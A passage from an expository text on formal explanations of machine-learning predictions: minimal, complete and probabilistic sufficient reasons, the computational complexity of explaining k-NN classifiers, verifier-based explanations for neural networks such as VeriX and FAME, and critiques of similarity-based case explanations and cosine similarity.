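A single prediction can have several minimal reasons, and a user who sees only one may misunderstand the others. Darwiche and Hirth imagine a college that admits applicants who passed its entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. "Exam and earlier application" is a minimal reason for admitting him, and so is "exam and work experience". If he sees only the first, he may think his work experience made no difference. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single minimal reason, so they would not use it for Greg's admission.

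Asking for the minimum reason does not always help, because there can be many. Suppose a label is positive when at least six of eleven yes-or-no features are positive, and all eleven are positive in the query. Any six of them form a minimum reason, so there are 462 minimum reasons. With 21 features and a threshold of 11, there are 352,716.

The choice can matter a great deal. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one other condition, which can be passing the exam, being male or coming from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her minimal reasons are "grades and exam" and "grades and hometown". Her admission did not depend on her hometown, since her grades and exam were enough. But the second reason proves that the classifier treats some other pair of applicants differently because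 of their hometowns. An auditor who saw only "grades and exam" would miss this.

They fix this by joining all the minimal reasons with "or" into what they call the complete reason. Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. Every prediction has only one complete reason, though it can be worded in logically equivalent ways, and it can be computed quickly if the classifier is already expressed as a suitable logical circuit.

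A complete reason can be long. In the three-feature example, the complete reason for the query 000 is "feature 3 is 0, or features 1 and 2 are both 0". That is the classifier's entire rule for negative labels, and a user has to read all of it to get an explanation of one prediction.

### Impossible inputs and rare exceptions

A sufficient reason has to hold for every input, including inputs that cannot exist, which can make reasons longer than necessary. For the 14-parameter network, 9 units alone is not a sufficient reason for "over", because the network would classify a driver with 9 units who weighed more than 180 kg as "under". If the developers allow only weights from 50 to 110 kg, 9 units is a sufficient reason without the driver's weight.

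Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, generalize this repair. They leave the classifier undefined on inputs that break known constraints, so a reason only has to hold for the remaining inputs. They prove that this never lengthens reasons and sometimes shortens them. In the three-feature example, suppose that features 1 and 3 can never both be 1, which rules out 101 and 111. The remaining inputs with feature 2 at 0 are 000, 001 and 100. All three are negative, so the reason {features 1 and 2} shrinks to {feature 2}.

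This repair is only as reliable as the constraints. A few drivers weigh more than 180 kg, and for them the shortened reason is false. A user who is told only "9 units" also cannot tell that the guarantee depends on a weight limit.

A probabilistic version tolerates exceptions. It accepts a set X if

$$\Pr\big[f(y)=f(x)\mid y_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in X\big]\ge \delta,$$

where δ is a threshold such as 0.95 and y is drawn at random from some distribution of inputs. If all eight inputs in the three-feature example are equally likely, holding feature 1 at 0 gives a negative label with probability 0.75. Anyone content with 75% can shorten {features 1 and 2} to {feature 1}.

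The shorter reason now depends on how common each input is, which developers usually have to estimate. If 011 made up half of all inputs where feature 1 is 0, the probability would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

Adding a feature can also make a probabilistic reason worse. For example, the query 001 is negative, and with all inputs again equally likely, fixing feature 1 alone gives a probability of 0.75. Fixing feature 3 as well leaves only 001 and 011, one negative and one positive, so the probability drops to 0.5. Adding features never breaks the guarantee of a strict sufficient reason, so Barceló and colleagues can check that such a reason is minimal by removing one feature at a time. For a probabilistic reason, this check could miss a smaller set that also meets the threshold.

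LIME and Anchor, two widely used tools that can explain any classifier's predictions, don't provide the strict guarantee either. Darwiche and Hirth regard them as computing approximations of sufficient reasons. An approximation is "optimistic" if it leaves out features that a reason needs, and "pessimistic" if it includes extra ones. Optimistic approximations are more dangerous because the user may believe that the features shown determine the label when they do not.

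### A guaranteed label can still be wrong

Neither repair makes the label more likely to be true, because the definitions refer to the classifier, f, but not to the breath test. In Darwiche and Hirth's strict sense, the k-NN classifier labels the driver "over" because she drank 9 units and ate lunch. This reason is minimal, and it is the only one. It is still poor evidence that she is over the limit, since it applies to a driver of any weight and treats eating lunch as a reason for the label "over".

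McSherry concedes a similar point about recommendations. The holiday that Top Case confirms is certain to remain the most similar one, but the user may not want it. McSherry planned to let the user continue the dialogue after the recommendation and add requirements that a holiday must meet.

Even so, a sufficient reason can expose a fault that a similar case hides. Driver A's record looks like sensible support for the label because he weighed about as much as the driver, drank about as much and was over the limit. The sufficient reason, "9 units and lunch, at any weight", looks wrong to anyone who knows that body weight affects blood alcohol.

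## The cost of computing formal explanations for nearest-neighbour and neural classifiers

With five drivers and three features, a person can find the sufficient reason "9 units and lunch" by hand. A working classifier may have thousands of cases and hundreds of features, or thousands of hidden units, and then a program has to search for the reason. How long the search takes depends on the classifier, the kind of reason the user wants and, for k-NN, the distance measure.

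### How computer scientists grade hard problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Explanation problems often fall into harder classes:

- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers a program can check quickly once it has a solution in hand. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to that group itself.
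- The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "no" answers a program can check quickly. For example, one input that keeps the chosen features but gets another label proves that they are not a sufficient reason.
- The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are a level higher, because even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these harder problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The complexity classes describe the worst case, so a particular instance may still be easy to solve.

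### Results for k-NN

Barceló and colleagues worked out the computational complexity of the main explanation tasks for k-NN classifiers with two labels and an odd k, under three distances. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. City-block distance adds up the absolute differences between their feature values. Hamming distance applies to yes-or-no features and counts how many differ.

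| Distance | k | Check a reason | Find a minimal reason | Find a minimum reason | Find a close counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Any fixed k | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| City-block | 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| City-block | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Hamming | 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
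| Hamming | 3 or more | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

Strictly, the last two columns give the complexity of two yes-or-no questions: whether a reason with at most a given number of features exists, and whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. The exact complexity class of the minimum-reason problem for city-block distance with k of 3 or more is still unknown.

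The similarity formula in the drink-driving example adds up absolute differences, so apart from the meal, it is a city-block distance with rescaled features. The classifier uses k = 3, and this combination falls in a row of the table where none of the four tasks is tractable. Computation is not a problem with five drivers, but it could be with a large case base and many features.

A program can often find a minimal reason quickly by starting with all the features and trying to drop each one in turn. It keeps a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. This takes one check per feature, so the search is fast if each check is fast.

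Minimum sufficient reasons are hard to compute under every distance, and a small example shows why. With k = 1 and the Hamming distance, the query 000 is classified as positive when the positive cases are 100, 010 and 001 and the negative cases are 110 and 011. A sufficient reason must include feature 1 or 2, or the input could become 110, and it must include feature 2 or 3, or the input could become 011. Feature 2 alone meets both requirements. Features 1 and 3 together also meet them and form a minimal reason, but a longer one.

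If each feature is a street junction and each negative case is a street between two junctions, then finding a minimum reason means choosing the fewest junctions so that every street has a chosen junction at at least one end. This is vertex cover, a standard NP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues show that any street map can be turned into a k-NN classifier in this way, so a fast method for finding minimum reasons would also solve vertex cover quickly.

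### Why Euclidean distance is easier

Let a and c be two stored cases and x an input. Under Euclidean distance, x is at least as close to a as to c if

$$\|x-a\|^2\le\|x-c\|^2 .$$

Multiplying out both sides gives

$$\|x\|^2-2a\cdot x+\|a\|^2\;\le\;\|x\|^2-2c\cdot x+\|c\|^2 .$$

The squared length of x appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$2(a-c)\cdot x\;\ge\;\|a\|^2-\|c\|^2 .$$

This is a linear condition on x, because it contains only fixed multiples of the features. For example, if a is (0, 0) and c is (3, 1), the inputs closer to a are those with 3x₁ + x₂ below 5, and the boundary is a straight line.

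A k-NN label depends only on comparisons of distance. An input is positive if at least (k+1)/2 positive cases are each as close to it as, or closer than, every negative case except at most (k−1)/2 of them. Each choice of positive cases and excluded negative cases gives a list of linear conditions on the input. Linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any input meets them all.

To check whether a set of features X is a sufficient reason for a negative label, the algorithm requires the features in X to keep the query's values, then runs one linear program for each choice of cases. If none has a solution, no input that agrees with the query on X can be positive, so X is a sufficient reason. The check for a positive label works the same way with the labels swapped. To find the closest counterfactual, the algorithm computes, for each list of conditions, the point nearest to the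 query that meets them. This also takes polynomial time.

For a fixed k, the number of choices is polynomial in the number of cases, but it can still be enormous. With 500 cases of each label and k = 1, there are 500 linear programs to solve. With k = 3, each of the 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of cases is combined with each of 500 left-out cases, which gives about 62 million programs. With k = 5, there are about 2.6 trillion. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under a widely believed assumption, any algorithm for computing counterfactuals has a running time whose exponent grows with k. A "polynomial" entry in the table therefore doesn't mean that the computation is practical unless k is very small.

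### Where the method fails for city-block distance

Under city-block distance, the same comparison between (0, 0) and (3, 1) is

$$|x_1|+|x_2|\;\le\;|x_1-3|+|x_2-1| .$$

Nothing cancels here, and the boundary bends. It runs along x₁ = 2 where x₂ is below 0, then diagonally from (2, 0) to (1, 1), then along x₁ = 1. The inputs (2, 0) and (1, 4) are each equally far from the two cases, but the point halfway between them, (1.5, 2), is closer to (3, 1). The boundary therefore can't be described by a single linear condition, because if two points meet such a condition, every point between them does too.

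A program could split the problem according to whether x's value for each feature lies below both cases' values, between them or above them. The condition is linear within each combination of these ranges, but 20 features give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations for a single pair of cases.

Barceló and colleagues separately prove that the problem is hard, since a bad method alone does not show this. For counterfactuals, they use the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether a bag with a weight limit can hold items worth at least half the total value. They need only two stored cases, one of each label, and k = 1. Each item becomes a feature, and moving that feature all the way adds the item's weight to the distance from the query. Most of the move brings the input closer to both cases equally. Only the last stretch, between the two cases' values, favours the case with the other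 label. The best strategy is therefore to move each feature all the way or not at all, so choosing which features to move is equivalent to choosing which items to pack.

Checking a reason under city-block distance is still easy when k = 1, because the copying test from the previous section works. It becomes hard when k = 3, because an input may have to be close to two cases at once, and moving towards one can mean moving away from the other. In the proof, each feature stands for a number and has to favour one of two cases by that amount. The label changes only if the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is another NP-complete problem.

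### Run times on handwritten digits

Some of these hard problems are manageable at moderate sizes. One example is the handwritten 4 in which 13 of 784 pixels had to change. The classifier used k = 1 and a case base of only 4s and 9s, with every pixel either black or white. Finding the closest counterfactual under Hamming distance is NP-complete, and there are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 13 pixels out of 784, but a solver can rule out most of them without trying each one.

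Barceló and colleagues tested their methods on a 2020 laptop, using subsets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and randomly generated yes-or-no data. They report that computing explanations took less than two minutes with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, even for NP-hard problems. They are more cautious when discussing the results, where they mention only up to a thousand cases. On the random data, a commercial optimisation program scaled much better than a solver for logical formulas, but it ran on eight threads and the logic solver on one.

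All the experiments used k = 1, where checking a reason is easy under all three distances. They therefore give no run times for k = 3 or more, where the table shows greater difficulty for city-block and Hamming distance.

### The deletion algorithm for neural networks

Dropping features one at a time also works for a neural network, provided that some program can check each step. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use this approach, which is known as deletion:

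1. Fix every feature at the query's value.
2. Free the next feature, together with those already freed, and ask a verifier whether any change to them can alter the label.
3. If no change can, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again and add it to the explanation.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about all of a network's outputs for some set of inputs. In Wu and colleagues' example with nine features, the verifier finds a change of label only when the algorithm tries to free feature 4, 5 or 8, so these three features form the explanation. Each time, the verifier also returns an input that gets a different label, so the user gets three counterfactuals without extra computation.

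The result is minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible reason, and it depends on the order in which the features are tested. The three-feature classifier of the previous section had two minimal reasons for the query 000, {feature 3} and {features 1 and 2}. Deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 frees the first two features and returns {feature 3}. Deletion in the order 3, 1, 2 frees feature 3 first, then must keep the other two, and returns {features 1 and 2}.

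VeriX tries to keep explanations short by ordering the features by how sensitive the network is to each. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAME* that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to find.

### Why each check is expensive

Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A unit therefore becomes linear once a verifier assumes a sign for its input. With a sign assumed for every unit, the whole network is linear and the check becomes a linear program, as it does for k-NN with Euclidean distance. But the number of combinations of signs doubles with each unit. Twenty units give about a million combinations, and the number grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

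Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced this computation with a solver that handles ReLU units directly. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the main idea is to delay splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible, so many splits never become necessary. Reluplex could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and Katz and colleagues tested it on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the verification problem as NP-hard. Deletion requires solving it once per feature, or 784 times for one MNIST image.

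*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that needs fewer checks. It tries to free half the remaining features in one check and splits that half again only if the check fails. A model's design can also reduce the work. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for these models in which the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and each check covers one small network instead of the whole model.

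### The guarantee covers only small changes

In the previous section, a sufficient reason had to hold whatever values the other features took. VeriX and its successors usually guarantee only that the label stays the same if no free feature changes by more than a fixed amount, ε. For MNIST, the usual ε is 0.05 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Changing a black pixel to white, as in the example of the 4 and the 9, far exceeds that limit.

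The choice of ε can change the explanation completely. The 14-parameter network labels a driver "over" if she drank more than one unit for every 20 kg of body weight, so it gives that label to the driver who weighs 80 kg and drank 9 units. If ε is 5% of each feature's range, her weight can vary by 3 kg and her alcohol by 1 unit. Nothing within those limits changes the label, so the algorithm frees every feature and returns an empty explanation. If ε is 30%, her alcohol can fall to 3 units, which would change the label, so the explanation is "9 units". With no limit, the explanation is "80 kg and 9 units".

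Wu and colleagues recommend a larger ε when the explanation comes out empty, but this gives the verifier a larger set of inputs to cover, which tends to make a proof harder. They also consider guarantees against every possible change too coarse to be useful in some applications. In images, for instance, most arbitrary combinations of pixel values do not form a recognizable picture.

### FAME and the sizes of explanations

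FAME tries to free many features at once. Checking them separately is not enough, because freeing two features together may change the label even if freeing either one alone does not. In the three-feature example, freeing feature 1 or feature 3 alone leaves the query 000 negative, but freeing both allows 101, which is positive.

FAME avoids this mistake by estimating the most each feature could help a competing label. If the total for a group of features is less than the current label's guaranteed lead, FAME can safely free the whole group. The estimates come from linear bounds that enclose the network's true output. These bounds are quick to compute but may overestimate the features' effect, so FAME sometimes keeps features it could have freed. It tightens the bounds by limiting how many more features can change at once, frees another group and repeats. VeriX+ can then check the remaining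 features exactly.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on four small image networks, two that classify MNIST digits and two that classify ten kinds of traffic signs. The two fully connected networks have 20 hidden units each. Each cell below gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time in seconds on a laptop.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
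|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

FAME was much faster than VeriX+ on three of the four networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also claim that its explanations are consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network. An explanation from FAME alone can be smaller than a minimal one from VeriX+, because the two methods may end up with different sets of features. The averages leave out images that keep their label under every change within ε, because their explanations would be empty.

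The largest network tested was ResNet-2B, a compact network with five convolutional layers that researchers use to test verifiers. It classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. VeriX+ with exact checks ran out of time or memory. On a data-centre graphics processor, FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, leaving 548 in the explanation. The reported average for the complete procedure is only 241 freed pixels, which would leave 783. The guarantee is sound, but the explanation is long and covers changes of at most 2/255 per pixel.

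### What to do when the verifier runs out of time

Exact verifiers need time limits. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the deletion algorithm has to keep that feature to be safe. The user then cannot tell which features matter and which were kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

De Palma and colleagues' method sorts features into those that the verifier proves can vary without changing the label, those for which it finds a change of label, and those that remain unknown. For a small breast-cancer classifier, the standard algorithm returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier found a change of label only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two. The new method returns features 6, 7, 8 and 9 and marks only feature 7 as unknown. This set is larger, but the user knows which features have a counterfactual.

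They also applied the method to a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units. For one image, the standard explanation covered so much of the image that they considered the explanation too coarse to mean anything. The pixels for which a change of label was known covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable way of turning the digit into another.

This shows that programs can get useful information about fairly large networks, but not that they can find minimal explanations for them. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that the necessary checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. It adds that exact verifiers often work with numerical tolerances, so even their guarantees are qualified. Minimum explanations, the smallest possible, are even harder to find. Wu and colleagues settle for minimal ones because methods for finding minimum ones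 are often too slow for large networks and images.

### Hard to compute and hard to read

Faster verifiers would not necessarily give people better explanations. After FAME and VeriX+, the explanations for the fully connected digit network still contain 224 of 784 pixels on average. Removing any one of them would break the guarantee, so the set has none of the redundancy found in decision-tree paths. But a person still has to work out what those pixels have in common.

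Some of the pixels are also in places where people would not think to look. Wu and colleagues show an explanation for a handwritten 2 that includes part of the empty background. They suggest that some of these pixels must be dark for the network to rule out a 0 or a 3. That reason is sensible, but the explanation only marks the pixels, so they had to supply the reason themselves.

By contrast, finding the 13-pixel counterfactual means solving an NP-complete problem, but most people can see at once what the pixels do because they correspond to visible differences between a 4 and a 9. How hard an explanation is to compute is therefore a poor guide to how much a person will learn from it.

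Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond L2* that grouping neighbouring pixels into patches, and freeing or fixing each patch as a whole, makes guaranteed explanations larger but easier to interpret. This approach still requires computationally demanding calls to a solver, which their own method avoids by reasoning about distances to prototypes instead of pixels.

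## What a similarity score leaves out

Finding a similar case takes much less computation than finding a sufficient reason, because a k-NN classifier already finds the nearest cases in order to assign a label. The driver who weighs 80 kg, drank 9 units and ate lunch would see driver A's record and perhaps his similarity score of 0.95, but she cannot work out the feature weights from them.

### Similar in what respects?

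The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar tells us very little until someone specifies how they are similar. Any two things share some properties but not all. Counting the shared properties doesn't help, because if belonging to any group of things counts as a property, every pair shares the same number. In a world that contained only the new driver and the five stored ones, there would be 63 such groups. Any two drivers would both belong to 16 of them, so by that count driver A is no more like the new driver than driver E is.

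Some properties matter more than others, but Goodman thought that their importance changes too easily with context to settle how similar two things are. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. A glass of water looks more like a glass of colourless acid than a glass of water dyed red, but a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together. Even a single quality can be ordered in more than one way. Middle C is close in pitch to the D next to it, yet it may sound more like the C an octave higher.

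A similarity formula supplies much of what Goodman asked for. Its features are the respects in which cases are compared, and its weights set how much each one counts. But the user sees only the score and has to guess the features and weights.

### How people compare things

People's guesses follow patterns that psychologists have studied. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes each object as a set of features, A for object a and B for object b, and measures how similar a is to b by

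$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β weight the three terms. For the letters E and F, the features could be their straight lines, and f could count them. E and F share three lines, and E has one more. If θ and α are 1 and β is 0, the similarity of F to E is 3, but the similarity of E to F is 2. The weighted formula for drivers, by contrast, always gives the same score in both directions.

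The importance of a feature also depends on which other items are being compared. Tversky asked one group of people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria. Sweden got 49% of the choices and Hungary 36%. For another group, he replaced Poland with Norway, and Sweden fell to 14% while Hungary rose to 60%. With Poland in the list, people tended to group the countries by political system, which put Austria with Sweden, but geography became the more natural division when Norway took Poland's place.

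In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) use such results to answer Goodman. They agree that the respects in which things are similar vary, but argue that context and the act of comparing fix them in systematic ways. In one experiment, they showed students an ambiguous shape beside a clear one. One ambiguous shape could be seen as having three prongs or four, and students tended to count as many prongs on it as on the shape beside it. For each ambiguous shape, the students gave an average of 15.75 descriptions that fitted the neighbouring shape and 4.86 that did not. When the shapes were unambiguous, the students mostly mentioned differences.

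Medin and colleagues add that Goodman overlooked the process of combining many properties into one judgement. If two things are alike in many ways, what we know about one may well hold for the other. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) also finds that his critique offers valuable insights but no reason to dismiss similarity altogether.

This defence does not help much with a displayed case, because the user's own comparison fixes the respects in which the cases are similar, and nothing ties that comparison to the classifier's formula. These experiments used shapes and countries, not explanations of predictions, but they suggest that a driver looking at A's record will find respects of her own, which may be the wrong ones.

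### The same cases with different weights

Suppose a classifier with k = 1 stores a positive case, A = (1, 3), and a negative case, B = (2, 1). The query is (0, 0). Distance is the weighted sum of the differences on the two features, so A is at distance w₁ + 3w₂ and B is at distance 2w₁ + w₂.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest case | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | B | Negative |
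| (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | Tie | Undecided |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 7 | A | Positive |

The query and the cases are the same in every row. The label is positive exactly when feature 1 has more than twice the weight of feature 2, and neither record contains that fact. A user could infer it from the label and both cases, but not from the nearest case alone, because she would not know which other case was farther from the query.

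Scaling a feature has the same effect as changing its weight. In the drink-driving example, alcohol has a range of 20 units. A driver who weighs 80 kg, ate lunch and drank nothing has B, A and D as her nearest cases, so the classifier labels her "under the limit". If the designer widens the range to 40 units to allow for heavier drinkers, each unit counts half as much. Driver C then replaces D among the nearest three, and the classifier labels the sober driver "over the limit". The stored records and the official weights of 2, 1 and 1 have not changed, so publishing the weights without the ranges would not reveal the cause.

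### What a distance means

A distance can mislead even when it is shown with its weights and ranges. Dodge (2022) concludes in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* that developers should show similar cases only for k-NN and methods like it, because for other models the cases do not accurately describe how the model works. Two of his other objections concern distance and can also apply to k-NN.

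First, a difference of the same size can change the label in one place but not in another. The 14-parameter network labels an 80 kg driver "over" if she drank more than 4 units. Suppose one pair of drivers drank 9 and 8 units, and another pair drank 4.5 and 3.5, with the query listed first and the stored case second. If everything else matches, both pairs have a similarity of 0.975, but the network gives the same label to both drivers in the first pair and different labels to those in the second. The score is the same for both pairs because it does not depend on where the decision boundary lies. A marginal case, which lies between the query and the boundary, would at least show which direction the boundary is in.

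Dodge's second objection is that leaving out a feature can reorder the neighbours. He makes the point with a diagram, and three invented cases show the same thing for a query at (0, 0) with equal weights:

| Case | Distance on both features | On feature 1 alone | On feature 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| S = (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| T = (1, 5) | 6 | 1 | 5 |

R is nearest when both features count. T moves from last place to first if feature 2 is dropped, and S is first if feature 1 is dropped. Dropping a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but a designer can publish a weight only for a feature that was recorded. The table of five drivers has no column for how long each person had been drinking, which Nugent and Cunningham's system ranked second, after the amount of alcohol.

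Dodge accepts that missing features probably harm every kind of explanation, but he expects them to do more harm to explanations that use similar cases, because these depend on distance. He contrasts chess, where the board contains everything relevant, with a car insurance decision explained to a customer by describing Claire, a similar earlier customer. Claire was 38, drove 850 miles a month, sometimes broke the speed limit and had one accident in the following year. Her record does not include her attitude to risk or how much she drank.

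If the similarity score leaves out a feature, this distorts both a k-NN classifier's vote and the choice of examples shown, so the examples still accurately show how the classifier reached its decision. The objection therefore weakens the case that the decision is justified more than the claim that the examples show how it was made.

### Leake's reply

In *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) acknowledges that the meaning of a distance can vary and that records may lack relevant features. He replies that researchers in case-based reasoning have found workable features in many domains, and that a system can explain its similarity measure as well as show the case. It might list its criteria or present more cases to mark the decision boundary.

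Leake also argues that similar cases shouldn't be expected to explain an answer well if case-based reasoning would be a poor way to solve the problem. Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Accidents are partly a matter of chance, so two very similar drivers can easily have different accident records in a given year, and a customer is right to be unimpressed by a comparison with Claire. House prices are more regular, so an estate agent who values a house by pointing to a similar one down the road has a better argument.

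This restriction is sensible, but it also relies on the weights, since whether similar problems have similar solutions depends on which problems count as similar. House prices may be regular if location has a large weight and irregular if the colour of the front door does. Goodman made much the same point about prediction when he remarked that the future will certainly be like the past, but that it is hard to know in what way. Leake's other suggestion, explaining the similarity measure, does answer Dodge, but it also implies that a case alone is often not enough.

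### Similarity between latent representations

Similarity is easiest to explain when it is based on named features, such as alcohol and body weight. Many systems instead measure similarity between a neural network's latent representations. A user would learn nothing from being told that two images agree closely on the 37th of ResNet-18's 512 latent numbers.

The individual numbers in a latent vector may not have a fixed meaning. For one family of models, *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that rotating the latent vectors, with a matching change in the prediction layer, leaves every prediction unchanged. Rotation also preserves distances, so the nearest cases stay the same even though the numbers change.

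Other changes do affect which cases are nearest. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that if two models assign identical probabilities to every label and their representations are varied enough, one model's latent vectors are a linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation can stretch some directions more than others. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that this preserves the information in the vectors but can change their cosine similarity, a popular measure that is higher when the angle between two vectors is smaller.

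The 14-parameter network shows how this happens. Divide the weights that produce its first latent number by ten, and multiply that number by ten in the final layer. The two changes cancel, so no driver's label or probability changes. These are the angles between the query's latent vector and those of the three stored drivers who ate lunch:

| Driver | Breath test | Angle in the original network | Angle after rescaling |
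|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over | 2.5° | 2.6° |
| B | Under | 8.6° | 5.6° |
| C | Over | 6.1° | 7.8° |

In the original network, the second most similar of these three drivers is C, who was over the limit. In the rescaled network it is B, who was under the limit. A display of the two most similar drivers would therefore show both on the same side of the limit in one network and on opposite sides in the other, although the networks give the same answer for every possible driver.

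Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this problem in linear recommender models. These models learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Training also includes a penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, stretching a dimension of the item vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the user vectors by the same factor changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. In an extreme case, one such rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero.

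If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosine similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these values best measure what people mean by similarity. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and found that different reasonable scalings gave very different results for which items belonged together. They proved their results only for linear models but expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because training often combines several penalties that affect the scale of each layer.

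Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching a dimension generally breaks that rule, so the scale of each dimension is no longer arbitrary. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not fix this, because the angles already depend on an arbitrary scale. Steck and colleagues also blame the freedom in the learned vectors and recommend training with cosine similarity, so the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. Such training can make a score well defined, but the user still does not learn in what ways two items are alike.

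### Stating what the cases share

One repair is to put the respects into words. Plaza, Armengol and Ontañón (2005), in *The Explanatory Power of Symbolic Similarity in Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a program from IIIA, a Spanish research institute for artificial intelligence, that replaces the score with a description true of both the query and the retrieved cases. They call this description a similitude term. The program, Lazy Induction of Descriptions or LID, builds it as follows:

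1. Start with an empty description, which covers every stored case.
2. Find the feature whose values divide the cases most nearly as the labels do, and add the query's value for that feature.
3. Keep only the cases that fit the longer description.
4. Stop when all the remaining cases have the same label. If no feature can separate them further, stop and take the majority label.

The user receives the label, the description and the cases that support it. In an example about identifying marine sponges, the description mentions only that the sponge has no gemmules (a kind of reproductive bud) and that its large skeletal needles have a particular smooth form.

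The same steps work on the drink-driving data once someone divides the numbers into categories. The categories could be 9 units or more, body weight under 85 kg, and type of meal. The first separates the five drivers by outcome, since A, C and E drank at least 9 units and were over the limit, while B and D drank less and were under it. LID's explanation would be that the new driver is over the limit because she drank at least 9 units, like A, C and E. This explanation includes E even though the weighted formula rated E the least similar to her.

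The description is also shorter than a list of everything the cases share. The new driver and A both drank at least 9 units, weigh less than 85 kg and ate lunch. Plaza and colleagues call the complete list of what two cases share their anti-unification, and argue that a shorter description can pick out more relevant cases. The shorter description also leaves out lunch, so the user doesn't have to wonder whether it mattered.

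Someone still has to choose the categories. If the cut-off were 8 units, the first description would also cover B, who was under the limit, and LID would have to add a condition that excludes him, such as weighing less than 85 kg. But the explanation now shows the cut-off, so a user can question it.

Other people can also test the description on cases of their own. Plaza and colleagues did this with a committee of programs, each with a private case base. When one program proposes a label with a description, the others look for stored cases that fit the description. Those with the proposed label are endorsing cases, and the rest are counterexamples. Confidence in the proposal is

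$$C=\frac{\text{endorsing cases}}{\text{endorsing cases}+\text{counterexamples}},$$

with both counts added up over the committee. In another sponge example, one program finds two endorsing cases and two counterexamples, which would give a confidence of 0.5 if no other program found any. The programs then use these confidences to weight their votes. The committee became more accurate, especially when some of its members were less competent than others. These experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show whether people understand the descriptions better than scores.

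LID checks a description only against the stored cases, whereas a sufficient reason must hold for every possible input. For the three-feature classifier, the two tests are equivalent when all eight inputs are stored. Given the query 000, LID then chooses "feature 3 is 0", which is the minimum sufficient reason. If 011 were missing from the case base, "feature 1 is 0" would also cover only negative cases, although the original classifier labels 011 positive. Plaza and colleagues therefore call a similitude term a partial description of a class, and different queries can produce different descriptions of the same class.

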